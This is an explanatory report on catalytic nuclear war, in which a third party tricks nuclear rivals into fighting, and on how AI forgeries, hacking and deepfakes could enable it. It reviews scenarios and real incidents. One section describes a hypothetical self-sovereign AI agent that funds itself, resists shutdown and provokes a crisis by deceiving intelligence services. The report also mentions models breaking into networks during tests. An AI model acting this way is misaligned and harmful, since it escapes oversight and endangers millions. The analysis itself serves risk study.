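# AI-enabled catalytic nuclear war: could a third party trick nuclear powers into fighting?

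## What is catalytic nuclear war, and why did Cold War strategists stop worrying about it?

A catalytic nuclear war is a nuclear war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off or widens. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being changed itself. Here the catalyst is a government or group that wants two rival powers to fight and expects to come through more or less intact. American strategists worried about this in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The worry faded over the next two decades, then returned when attention turned to new nuclear states and terrorists. Since 2021, a few writers have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes such a war easier to start.

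In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Ankit Panda (2026) labels two nuclear-armed adversaries A and B, and an outsider C. C deliberately tries to start a war between A and B, or to escalate an existing crisis, because it has something to gain. If C blunders into a border clash and the great powers are drawn in, the result may be just as bad, but the war isn't catalytic in this sense because C didn't intend it.

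The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a different sense. In Narang's "catalytic posture", a small nuclear state hints that it might reveal or use its weapons so that a stronger patron will step in on its behalf. The small state has no particular wish to see two other powers destroy each other. The two ideas overlap, because Panda's definition also covers an ally that stirs up a crisis to draw in its patron. But that patron knows which state wants its help, whereas the classic catalytic war depends on a mistake about who did what.

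### The Nth country

Around 1960, only a handful of states had nuclear weapons, and strategists used the term "Nth country problem" for the trouble they expected from whichever countries got them next. In the catalytic version of this problem, a third country secretly strikes one superpower, which blames the other and retaliates. The other superpower answers, and the third country, now the least damaged of the three, becomes much stronger relative to what is left of them. Peter Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits the argument to the strategist Herman Kahn and adds that the "small" nuclear state should be read as China. James Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, notes that some scholars thought the third country, if unscathed, might also dictate how the war ended.

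In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, Kahn (1960) named China as the country most likely to grow rich in total while staying poor per head, and so keep the outlook of a "desperate claimant on the world's resources". He also expected many Nth countries. In a 1965 passage reproduced in *Herman Kahn*, John Wohlstetter's (2010) compendium of Kahn's writings, he imagined fifty or sixty inexperienced nations buying nuclear weapons within a year or two of each other, sometime in the 1980s or 1990s. In 2018, Hayes counted nine nuclear-armed states.

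Kahn's views on catalytic war itself are easiest to establish for 1962, when he published *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. By Wohlstetter's account, the book sorts wars into four categories: inadvertent war, war by miscalculation, calculated war, and catalytic war, which a third party starts. Wohlstetter's example of catalytic war is the First World War, which fits only loosely because the assassins at Sarajevo wanted Austria out of Bosnia and were hardly plotting a war among the great powers. Kahn also warned in the book that once small nations had nuclear weapons, the danger of "arranged accidents" would rise along with the danger of real ones.

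It is unclear whether catalytic war was an idea from RAND, a research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. A magazine editor introducing one of Kahn's articles in 1960 placed him on RAND's staff. But he wrote his first big book, *On Thermonuclear War*, only a year before leaving to form the Hudson Institute, according to WordDisk's entry on the book, so the 1962 list of categories came out after he had gone. RAND's short summary of *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) doesn't mention catalytic war, though a summary that short proves little. Kahn was plainly thinking about how wars start while he worked at RAND, but the firmest evidence for the category itself dates from after he left.

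The physicist Donald Kobe modelled this fear in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). According to Johnson, Kobe began with a third-party attack that the victim blames on the wrong state, setting off a "chain reaction of retaliation and counter-retaliation". For each country, Kobe derived five matrices, or tables of values, which Hayes lists as suspicion, retaliation, destruction, catalytic war utility and casualties. The names suggest a sequence in which suspicion leads to retaliation, which causes destruction and casualties. "Utility" is an economist's term for how much an outcome is worth to someone, and here it presumably means what each country would gain or lose from such a war. It makes sense to separate suspicion from retaliation, because one country can suspect another without retaliating.

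Hayes calls catalytic war a serious policy concern of the 1950s, but Ithiel de Sola Pool observed in *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961) that writers on deterrence focused on a deliberate first strike and sometimes added accidental and catalytic war as "afterthoughts". Pool himself thought the greatest danger was a limited war that escalated.

### How A gets it wrong

A third party that explodes a bomb still cannot make one nuclear power attack another, as Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960): "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Schelling, then an economist at Harvard, compared a third party's "mischief" to a meteor that looks like a missile on radar, because either one leads to war only if a government decides to shoot. He had been reading the novels of the day, including Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown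 origin falls on Tel Aviv, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Schelling thought war started too easily in this plot, and he wanted to know why some incidents lead to war and others do not.

A state makes this decision through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures it uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear launch. One part of NC3 is early warning, the satellites, radars and analysts that report a possible incoming attack. A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. After a real explosion, A has to work out who was responsible, which is called attribution. If C has made its strike look like B's, the strike is a false-flag operation.

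Schelling argued that A may not wait to learn what happened, because waiting may look more dangerous than shooting. Suppose both sides believe that whoever fires first will fare much better. After an unexplained explosion, A has to consider that B may be about to strike, and that B may fire because it expects A to. Attacking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack is called pre-emption. A related policy is launch on warning, which means firing once an attack is detected and before it lands. Schelling saw that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter very well, but when the warning comes its owner must either act, and perhaps start a war over a false alarm, or wait, and perhaps lose the force if the alarm is real.

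Missiles in hardened silos, on submarines or on aircraft already in the air ease this choice, because they can survive an attack and be used to retaliate later. If B knows that A can wait, B also has less reason to fear a panicky strike from A, and so less reason to launch one itself.

Strategists distinguish three kinds of escalation. Escalation is accidental when it happens by error or without proper authority, for example when an officer fires a missile without orders. It is inadvertent when one side does something not meant to escalate, such as moving submarines out of harm's way, and the other side takes it for preparation to attack. It is deliberate when leaders knowingly choose it. Catalytic war does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because C acts deliberately, while A's leaders may give a properly authorized order to retaliate but base it on false information. Johnson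 calls a nuclear war accidental if no state involved made a "deliberate and properly informed decision" to use nuclear weapons, so a war that C deliberately provoked can still count as accidental under his definition.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to explain both why the fear faded and why it returned. They are illustrative and are not Kobe's.

Suppose C secretly explodes a nuclear weapon in A. A blames B with probability 0.7, blames C with probability 0.2, and reaches no conclusion with probability 0.1. A retaliates half the time against whomever it blames. The chance of a war between A and B is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the chance that A retaliates against C is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Suppose also that C's leaders value a war between their rivals at 10 and their own destruction at −1,000. A group with no territory might also value the war at 10 but lose only 10 if A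 catches it.

| Outcome | Probability | Worth to a small state | Worth to a group with no territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B go to war | 0.35 | 10 | 10 |
| A retaliates against C | 0.10 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Neither | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected result | | −96.5 | +2.5 |

The plot would be a terrible gamble for the small state, C, even though it is quite likely to work and more than three times as likely to succeed as to bring retaliation on C. To break even, C would have to cut the chance of retaliation against itself from 10 percent to 0.35 percent. So A needs only a modest chance of identifying the culprit to deter it, provided the culprit has a country to lose.

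This is roughly what critics of the idea argued. Johnson writes that a minor power might manage to hide its part in starting a world war, but discovery would almost guarantee its destruction, and no likely gain could outweigh that. Hayes says worry about China eased for the same reason. Soon after China began testing its own weapons in the 1960s, Washington and Moscow saw that they could retaliate overwhelmingly against it. The worry eased further as China settled on a small deterrent force and toned down its nuclear rhetoric after the Cultural Revolution. Hayes thinks the original fear reflected a dismissive American view of whether leaders facing an overwhelming enemy would behave rationally. The example supports him, because expecting C to attack means assuming that its leaders barely mind losing their country.

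There was a second reason, and it works on a different part of the sum. Johnson says that better early warning, better channels between Washington and Moscow, and a good deal of tacit cooperation did much to reduce the danger. In the example, suppose that A can check with B before doing anything, and so retaliates against B only one time in twenty. The chance of an A–B war drops from 0.35 to 0.035. With nothing else changed, the group with no territory now expects −0.65 in place of +2.5. Punishment deters only those who have something to lose, whereas a cool-headed A spoils the plot for nearly everyone. (Nearly, because a group that did not mind being caught at all would still expect a small gain.)

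These rough calculations leave out fallout, the collapse of trade and the chance that others discover C's role after the war, all of which make the plot worse for C. They also assume C already has a bomb, but getting one is the hardest part for a terrorist group.

Hayes thinks the fear of catalytic war helped push the United States and the Soviet Union to try to keep nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands, partly because both dreaded state-sponsored nuclear terrorism.

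### The return of the idea

Hayes writes that the idea came back "with a vengeance" at the end of the Cold War. The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly left several new states with nuclear weapons on their soil, India and Pakistan built up independent forces, and North Korea followed more slowly. Evidence also emerged that insurgents and terrorist networks were trying to get nuclear weapons. Johnson traces talk of nuclear terrorism to the mid-1970s and thinks it became urgent with the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the exposure in 2003 of A. Q. Khan's network, which had been supplying nuclear know-how to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

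A terrorist group looks much more like the last column of the table than like China in 1960. In 2010 the strategic-studies scholar Robert Ayson, whom Hayes quotes, concluded that it was "just possible" for a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, to start a chain of events ending in a massive exchange between nuclear states. Johnson writes that if terrorists set off a nuclear weapon during a crisis like the one between India and Pakistan in 2019, they could claim that the rival government had approved the attack, and frightened leaders might not believe its denials. In the example, a crisis makes A more likely to blame B and more likely to act on that belief.

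Hayes gives three arguments for still taking catalytic war seriously, each narrower than the last. The first is that inadvertent nuclear war is possible at all. Strategic analysts have put the chance at between 0.1 and 1 percent a year, which compounds to between about 5 and 40 percent over fifty years, though Hayes acknowledges that these estimates are subjective and have no objective basis. The second is that terrorism may be the trigger that nuclear states can least directly control, and it may coincide with other triggers. A terrorist explosion could set off the warning systems of a state that launches on warning, or it could come when leaders were hurried and already expecting the worst. The third is that such an attack could take many forms. Hayes's categories range from a credible threat, through sabotage of a reactor or its spent fuel, to a nuclear detonation, and they differ greatly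 in how much damage they do and how clearly they point to a culprit.

This argument shows that the danger exists, but it gives little sense of its size, because almost any danger has a probability greater than zero. Hayes and Ayson also depart somewhat from Kahn and Kobe, because the terrorists they describe need not want a war between A and B. The terrorists may only want to destroy a city, and war then follows because the states misread one another. That risk is real, but it is catalytic in the strict sense only when the terrorists intend to cause the war.

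A non-state group would still need a weapon or nuclear material. Johnson reports that experts rate the chance of such a group stealing weapons-grade material and setting off a bomb as extremely low, though not zero. But his definition of catalytic war also includes a simulated attack, which a third party could carry out without a bomb.

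## How could AI let a third party start such a war?

A third party without nuclear weapons might also hijack another country's weapons. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) imagined an outsider that sees tension rising between two nuclear-armed states, A and B, both its adversaries, and decides to turn them on each other. Suppose A and B are already fighting a limited conventional war, and A is using autonomous weapons, which can carry out much of their task without a human operator. The outsider hacks one and sends it against a target A has so far avoided, such as one of B's strategic bases. If this happens during heavy fighting, B has little time to work out who was responsible, so it retaliates against A and the war escalates.

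In this scenario, the escalation begins with conventional weapons and only later makes a nuclear exchange more likely. Horowitz and colleagues also considered an outsider hacking an uncrewed aircraft or vessel that carries nuclear weapons, with nobody on board to shut it down, but they thought this less likely. That risk depends on whether militaries build such craft. In 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's nuclear bomber command said he wanted a person aboard the new B-21.

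### Changing what A believes

In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson describes a third party that, unlike Kobe's attacker, does not have to strike anyone. It can simulate an attack or cause a false alarm, so that one or both rivals think an attack is imminent and that pre-emption is their best option.

Much therefore depends on how leaders form beliefs in a hurry. Johnson uses psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgment and slow, deliberate reasoning, and expects the fast kind to prevail in a nuclear crisis. People tend to read ambiguous evidence as confirming what they already think, so after an alarm, a routine troop movement looks menacing. They are also bad at judging probability, and often treat unlikely events, such as a third party forging the evidence, as impossible.

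Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could help to cause a nuclear war without any malicious intent, by amplifying leaders' blind spots, flooding them with information and speeding up escalation. If they are right, a third party would only have to add to existing confusion.

### Four conditions that make it worse

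Johnson names four conditions that could push a crisis between nuclear rivals towards war, and he expects AI to aggravate all of them.

One factor is information complexity. The US Air Force describes modern intelligence in terms of volume, velocity, variety and veracity, the last because much of it is noise. Leaders who depend on this information are vulnerable if someone corrupts it, and they may not be able to tell where a given item came from. Johnson adds that as more data arrives during a crisis, analysts become more likely to see a pattern that isn't there. Too little information is also dangerous, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may prefer to strike early.

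A simple calculation supports him. Suppose analysts watch 20 separate signs of war preparation, and each looks abnormal on one day in 20 for innocent reasons. Three or more will look abnormal together on about 8 percent of days. With 100 signs, that rises to 88 percent. Competent analysts would allow for this by requiring more abnormal signs before raising an alarm, but frightened analysts might not.

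Another condition is the growing automation of NC3. Operators at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of one, so computer help is clearly useful. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which is called automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it had not flagged, and followed it even when their training suggested the plane was at risk. In 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, although a person had the final decision each time. So a third party that fools the machine may not need to fool the person separately.

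Johnson concedes that modern NC3 has many backups, so a single malfunction is unlikely to cause a war. He worries more about several failures at once, where trouble in one system sets off alarms in others. Such failures rarely coincide by chance, but an intruder could try to cause them together.

Some states are more exposed than others. Johnson and Horowitz et al. both argue that a government has more reason to automate if it doubts its weapons would survive a first strike. Such a government may also fear missing a real attack more than it fears a false alarm. Horowitz et al. cite work by the analyst Lora Saalman suggesting that Chinese officials think this way, whereas American officials worry more about false alarms. A warning system tuned to miss nothing will raise more false alarms and should be easier for a third party to set off. Johnson also expects authoritarian rulers to like automation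 because it keeps control of nuclear weapons in few hands. His evidence is thin, though, and he notes that China keeps its warheads separate from its missiles under strict central control.

The third condition is disinformation. When he was writing, Johnson worried most about generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes forgeries while another tries to detect them. He imagined fake recordings of leaders talking in private, fake footage of an atrocity that makes the public demand revenge, and false accounts of events that hide who did what. Such material could reach leaders through their intelligence services, or it could reach voters, who then pressure the leaders. He cites research suggesting that people believe fakes more because the fakes fit what they already think than because of gullibility, so even a forgery that is easy to debunk can succeed. In 2016, a false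 news story provoked a nuclear warning from Pakistan's defence minister.

Johnson insists that a threat assessment should include both the probability that someone plants a forgery and the probability that it then causes escalation. In a note, he grants that planting a false story on social media is fairly easy but would probably not raise the danger much, because the source might lack credibility, the timing might be wrong, or detection algorithms might catch it. This is a large concession, since he also calls these methods cheap and accessible.

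Finally, there are more nuclear rivalries than before. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 possible pairs, and Johnson lists five as competitive: India and Pakistan, the United States with each of Russia, China and North Korea, and perhaps India and China. The states in each pair have their own doctrines and views of what counts as a provocation, and he thinks their means of calming a crisis are weak. More rivalries should also mean more crises for a third party to exploit. More nuclear states also mean more suspects, which ought to slow a careful government down, though this helps less where a victim has one obvious enemy. Johnson left this condition out of the shorter version he wrote for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, but kept the other three.

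### Four scenarios

Johnson illustrates the argument with four fictional scenarios. Each is a chain of beliefs and responses, and some links are much weaker than others.

In the cyber false flag, C attacks the computer systems of both A and B and makes each attack look like the other country's work. A concludes that B is responsible and is about to strike, so A strikes first. B sees unprovoked aggression and fights back. Johnson, citing Herbert Lin's earlier work on cyber conflict, calls this deception a "double-sided catalytic attack". One advantage of deceiving both sides is that B's accusations against A will be sincere, and A may take them as a pretext for war.

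The weakest step in this scenario is A's inference from "B hacked us" to "B is about to attack us". Johnson partly supports it, arguing that even if A finds malware that can only spy, A may fear that it could also disable early warning. Russian strategists once proposed treating an attack on their early-warning systems as a sign of an impending nuclear strike, although the final version of Russia's military doctrine left this out.

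In Johnson's next scenario, which he calls cyber-terrorism against early warning, C floods social media and crowdsourcing platforms with false images and location data suggesting that A's mobile missile launchers are moving suspiciously. C does not tamper with any satellite or radar. B cannot establish whether the reports are true, its public demands a response, and B escalates. In the Modern War Institute version, the pressure comes from B's military command, and B launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike. The scenario rests on strong assumptions, because B would have to act on the images without confirmation from its own satellites and without believing A's denials. Johnson accepts that the plot could fail if software exposes the forgery or A reassures B through a private channel.

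In the drone scenario, an insurgent group sponsored by A sends a swarm of tiny autonomous drones over B's territory to gather intelligence. B reasons that no unsponsored group could manage this, blames A, and takes the flight as preparation for an attack. If B then destroys the drones, A must accept the loss or escalate. Unlike the other scenarios, this is inadvertent escalation by the usual definition, because B is right that A is behind the group, and the group is trying to spy, not to start a war. Johnson also cites experts who expect terrorists and insurgents to be able to field autonomous drones without a state sponsor within two decades, after which a sophisticated swarm would no longer be evidence of a government's involvement. The Modern War Institute version omits this scenario.

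In the deepfake scenario, C is a state that hires hackers to make a fake video of B's senior commanders planning a first strike on A. C then leaks the video into the AI-assisted systems that A uses to collect and analyse intelligence. A reacts, and B, which has planned nothing, sees A preparing to attack and fears losing its leadership in the opening minutes. B escalates quickly, and its behaviour, which the forgery helped cause, now seems to confirm the video. Johnson notes that someone might detect the forgery at any stage, and that empathy or restraint on either side could stop the sequence.

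### What the scenarios assume

Johnson says all four stories assume that the rivals are already in a crisis or a period of tension, that the parties have unequal information, and that the operations are technically feasible now or soon will be.

Whether a forgery convinces A that an attack is coming depends more on whether there is already a crisis than on the forgery itself. Suppose A's analysts obtain a video that is 20 times as likely to turn up if B is planning an attack as if it is not. In peacetime they might put the chance of an imminent attack at 1 in 10,000, and the video would raise it to about 1 in 500, which is enough to justify making inquiries. In a crisis they might start from 1 in 20, and the same video would raise the chance to slightly better than even. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens with any evidence that is suggestive but not conclusive. A also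 has time to check the video in peacetime, so C has to wait for a crisis or create one.

Unequal information means that B knows what its own forces are doing and A does not. Without this gap, a third party would have very little to exploit. If A could see B's launchers in their garrisons, false reports that they had moved would fail at once. If A could see that B's commanders had issued no unusual orders, the deepfake would be much less convincing. If B could prove that it had not attacked A's networks, the false flag would also fail.

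Technical feasibility is harder to assess because the scenarios differ so much. An attack on NC3 would need reconnaissance, detailed knowledge of the target and its backups, rehearsal, and an understanding of how its operators think. Johnson thinks this is beyond opportunistic or less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier. A false-flag cyber operation requires less scientific expertise than a nuclear weapons programme, but it still requires an organization that can gather intelligence and keep secrets. Posting false images takes almost no skill or resources, but the easiest deceptions are the ones a government has most reason to doubt. If the harder attacks are not feasible, C can still spread rumours, but it cannot corrupt the sources that A trusts most.

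Johnson says his subject is the means available to non-state actors, not their motives for starting such a war. He acknowledges in his notes that the false-flag and deepfake scenarios need extra assumptions about what the plotter hopes to gain, and he calls sparking a nuclear confrontation a "sub-rational act". His article makes the attempt look easier, but the Cold War objection about retaliation still applies to a state with cities to lose, like the one in his deepfake scenario.

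Johnson argues that "politics and the breakdown of human bargaining" ultimately lead to conflict, and that AI, drones and deepfakes are tools that aggravate human choices and biases rather than machines that would start the war on their own. This makes his argument more believable, since it does not require anyone to give a computer the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It also means that in every chain of events leading to war, people could decline to act.

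### From the article to the book

Johnson developed these ideas in *AI and the Bomb* (2023). The review in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) describes the book's opening, a fictional "flash war" between China and the United States in June 2025. In less than two hours, both sides have used nuclear weapons or been hit by them and millions of people are dead. Afterwards, nobody can explain exactly what happened. The danger in this story comes from technologies combining in ways nobody foresaw, rather than from a deliberate plot.

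The book's main addition is an "AI-security dilemma". In an ordinary security dilemma, one state arms to defend itself, which frightens its neighbours into arming too. According to Arms Control Today, Johnson thinks AI makes this worse for three reasons. Breakthroughs may come so fast that states feel they must move first. Civilian technology, such as commercial satellites, can have hidden military uses. And private companies drive much of the development, so governments have to worry about firms as well as each other.

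Johnson argues in the book that states and groups without nuclear weapons could use AI to exploit the arsenals of those that have them. This would widen the list of possible culprits and make rivals more suspicious before any culprit acts. During the Cold War, the number of nuclear-armed states gave a rough idea of how many actors could start a nuclear war. If Johnson is right, the count would have to include anyone with sufficiently capable offensive AI.

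### An AI agent as the third party

The third party in the scenarios above is human. In September 2026 Panda proposed that it might instead be a "self-sovereign" AI that pays for its own computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such a system as one that acquires and spends its own resources, and plans and acts through digital interfaces, without needing a person to keep it running. It could rent a new host whenever it lost an old one. Panda points out that this would make it much harder to shut down than a model confined to one company's data centre.

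In Panda's scenario, the agent might be pursuing a goal other than nuclear war, such as more computing power, and a crisis might help it. If A and B were competing to regulate advanced AI, and their efforts threatened the data centres that the agent runs on, a confrontation between them could be a useful distraction. Panda therefore supplies a motive that Johnson left out, one that does not require anyone to want a nuclear war. The motive has limits, because a full nuclear war would probably destroy much of the infrastructure the agent depends on. The danger would come from an agent that provoked a crisis for its own purposes and misjudged how far it would escalate.

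Panda suggests that the agent could pay a militia to start violence on a disputed border, send one government false messages in the other's name, or create conditions in which an ally asks its nuclear-armed patron for protection. The agent would not need access to nuclear systems, so this scenario differs from the more familiar fear of an automated launch system going wrong.

Panda's most elaborate example is an AI agent that poses online as a human analyst of B's missile programme. Over time it builds an excellent record, journalists cite it, and A's intelligence services quietly follow it. Then, in a crisis, it publishes fabricated but consistent evidence that B has moved warheads to a forward base. A's analysts believe it because it has never been wrong, conclude that they would have less warning of an attack, and raise their alert level. The agent's record gives the false evidence a credibility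 that the unsourced images in Johnson's second scenario lack. Panda admits that the deception requires A not to be using equally capable AI to check the claim.

Some of the relevant capabilities already exist. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), the platform Spore.fun has since 2024 run AI agents that hold their own digital wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves, and create successor agents. Its security hardware can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who deployed the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares these incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after humans launch it, and is sceptical of inferring malice from such accidents.

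The rest is conjecture. Panda writes only that a plausible instance of self-sovereign AI is probably getting closer, and he calls the plausibility of his scenarios debatable. Agents that sell tokens to keep themselves running are a long way from one that works out that a border war would serve its interests, arranges the war and deceives an intelligence service. The models that broke into networks showed some of the necessary skill, but they were carrying out tasks that engineers had given them, and the networks belonged to companies rather than being part of NC3.

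Panda's last point needs fewer of these assumptions. If A discovers an AI agent interfering in its affairs during a crisis and cannot prove where it came from, A may conclude that B controls it. In older versions of catalytic war, finding the real culprit clears B because the culprit is clearly a separate party, such as a terrorist group or a third country. Finding an AI agent does much less to clear B, since B could have built, hired or released it. B might truthfully say that nobody controls the agent, but it would also say this if it controlled the agent itself.

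## Would a nuclear-armed state be fooled?

For a third party's deception to make A attack B, four things must happen. The falsehood must reach people who can influence a military decision, they must believe it, they must order a military response because of it, and nobody must correct the mistake before the response goes ahead. B must then fight back for there to be a war.

The first link corresponds to Johnson's probability that someone plants a forgery, and the other three to his probability that it then causes escalation. Johnson gives no number for any of the links, and neither do Hayes, Panda, or Slovic and Lin. The subjective estimates that Hayes reports cover inadvertent nuclear war from every cause, so they don't show how often a forgery would succeed.

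Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, offer a formula for a related problem, how smaller wars draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers get involved, that this escalates, and that efforts to calm things down fail. But they judge these factors only in words such as "likely", and they warn that these describe whether a factor will rise, not by how much.

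A crisis can make a forgery more believable and the later links more likely to hold, and these effects multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forgery has a 50 percent chance of reaching decision-makers in peacetime, and that each of the other three links then has a 10 percent chance of holding. The forgery would lead to an attack once in 2,000 attempts. If a crisis tripled the chance at each of those three links, it would lead to an attack about once in 74 attempts, or 27 times as often. A crisis probably does affect all three together, because officials are frightened and have less time to check the evidence before they act.

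### Five real cases

No third party is publicly known to have brought two nuclear powers close to war with an AI forgery. Each case below has some elements of that scenario.

| Case | Did AI play a part? | Was a third party trying to provoke a war? | Were both rivals nuclear-armed? | What happened | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False story about an Israeli threat, 2016 | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, Pakistan and Israel | Pakistan's defence minister gave a nuclear warning on Twitter | Israel's defence ministry debunked the story |
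| False story about a B-52 in Lithuania, 2017 | Johnson says so, but probably not | Unclear | Yes, if the rivals are the US and Russia | The story spread on social media | There was no known military response to stop |
| Fake evacuation alerts in South Korea, 2017 | No sign of it | Sender's motive unknown | Yes, the US and North Korea | Messages told American military families to leave | US Forces Korea said the alerts were fake |
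| Deepfake during the India–Pakistan fighting, May 2025 | Yes | No sign of it | Yes | Indian news outlets ran a false admission of losses | Fact-checkers exposed the video |
| False report about a Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes, a chatbot | No, it was an error | Yes, the US and China | US forces prepared to board the ship | Officials checked the report |

In 2016, a fake news story fooled Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif. A site called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria, and Asif reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Johnson's *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, published by the Modern War Institute, opens with this episode. The story was a poor fake, since it attributed the threat to a man who was no longer Israel's defence minister. But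 tweeting is a much smaller step than putting missiles on alert, and Pakistan and Israel were not in a military crisis at the time.

The fake alerts in South Korea came in September 2017, when tension over North Korea's nuclear programme was high. If American families had started leaving in large numbers, North Korea could have taken it as a sign that Washington was about to attack. A third party could therefore mislead a nuclear-armed state without fooling its intelligence service, by tricking ordinary people into a real evacuation that the state would then see. No evacuation followed the 2017 alerts, however, and there is no public evidence that the sender was trying to alarm North Korea.

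According to Johnson's Modern War Institute article, the Lithuanian story was a deepfake video that circulated on Russian social media and claimed an American B-52 bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building. The label "deepfake" is doubtful, because the word only came into use at the end of 2017, for videos in which software swapped one person's face for another's, and inventing a bombing accident doesn't require AI. The story was also unlikely to start a war, because the United States knew where its own aircraft were and an accident in Lithuania would give Russia little reason to attack.

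During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting that his country had lost two jets. The video spread from social media to several Indian news outlets. This is decent evidence for the first link, at least for journalists and the public. It is weak evidence for the third, because a video of the enemy admitting losses gives nobody a reason to strike first. There is no public sign that commanders on either side acted on it.

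Five cases are too few to estimate how often deceptions succeed, and the sample is skewed. Hoaxes that officials dismiss rarely make the news, so the known cases may make governments look more gullible than they are. But a government that was badly fooled has a strong reason to hide it.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described preparations to intercept the ship, citing four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the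 US Military Start a War* (2026).

Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked harder at the report and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence work.

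CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN could not establish where it was going either. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN itself says more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the Americans to board the ship, China to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and one side to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps is impossible, but the evidence covers only events before any boarding.

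The case gives no direct support to the first link in a catalytic plot, because the falsehood began inside the US military and no outsider had to plant it. It strongly supports the second, since people with the power to send aircraft believed the report. It only partly supports the third, because forces were preparing to board a ship, and the false belief was about its cargo rather than an imminent Chinese attack. As for the fourth link, somebody corrected the mistake, but only just in time. The officials also had more time to check than they would in a missile alert, because a cargo ship is slow and a few hours' delay would have done little harm.

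The way the chatbot worked gives some indirect support for the first link. An outsider would struggle to alter classified intercepts, but anyone can publish false information on the web. A system that combines the two in a single answer could give a planted story some of the authority of secret intelligence. CNN's account doesn't say that any of the public material was false, so the chatbot may have misread accurate information.

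Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked actor that was using its Claude models to track US naval positions from public sources and to research vulnerabilities in ships' communications equipment. The actor was gathering information for targeting rather than planting false information, but a good deception would need some of the same research.

The Pentagon was also adopting AI faster than it was developing ways to check it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force. CNN found that different parts of the military and intelligence community used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies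 for Congress. In 2022, the Pentagon assigned an office to oversee responsible use of AI. By February 2026, that office had filled three of its ten authorized positions.

Military officials have said publicly that they worry about deliberate deception too. In August 2026, a US special operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception threatened future operations and raised the chances of a large conflict (Tucker, 2026). Officials said the information environment was already "much less transparent" than in the past and that AI would make it worse. They are well placed to know what deceptions their forces encounter, so the warning deserves some weight. But it came months after the ship incident, in which no outsider had deceived the special operations analyst.

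Expert warnings are also a poor guide to the odds. Herbert Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026) includes three scenarios in which AI distorts perceptions, contaminates intelligence or confuses the signals that nuclear states send each other. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which published the essay, calls them hypothetical. Political attention is no better a guide. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, discussion of AI and nuclear risk has spread to the United Nations, US–China summits and Congress, but much of it concerns putting AI into nuclear decision-making, which a catalytic plot doesn't require.

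### Who believes a deepfake?

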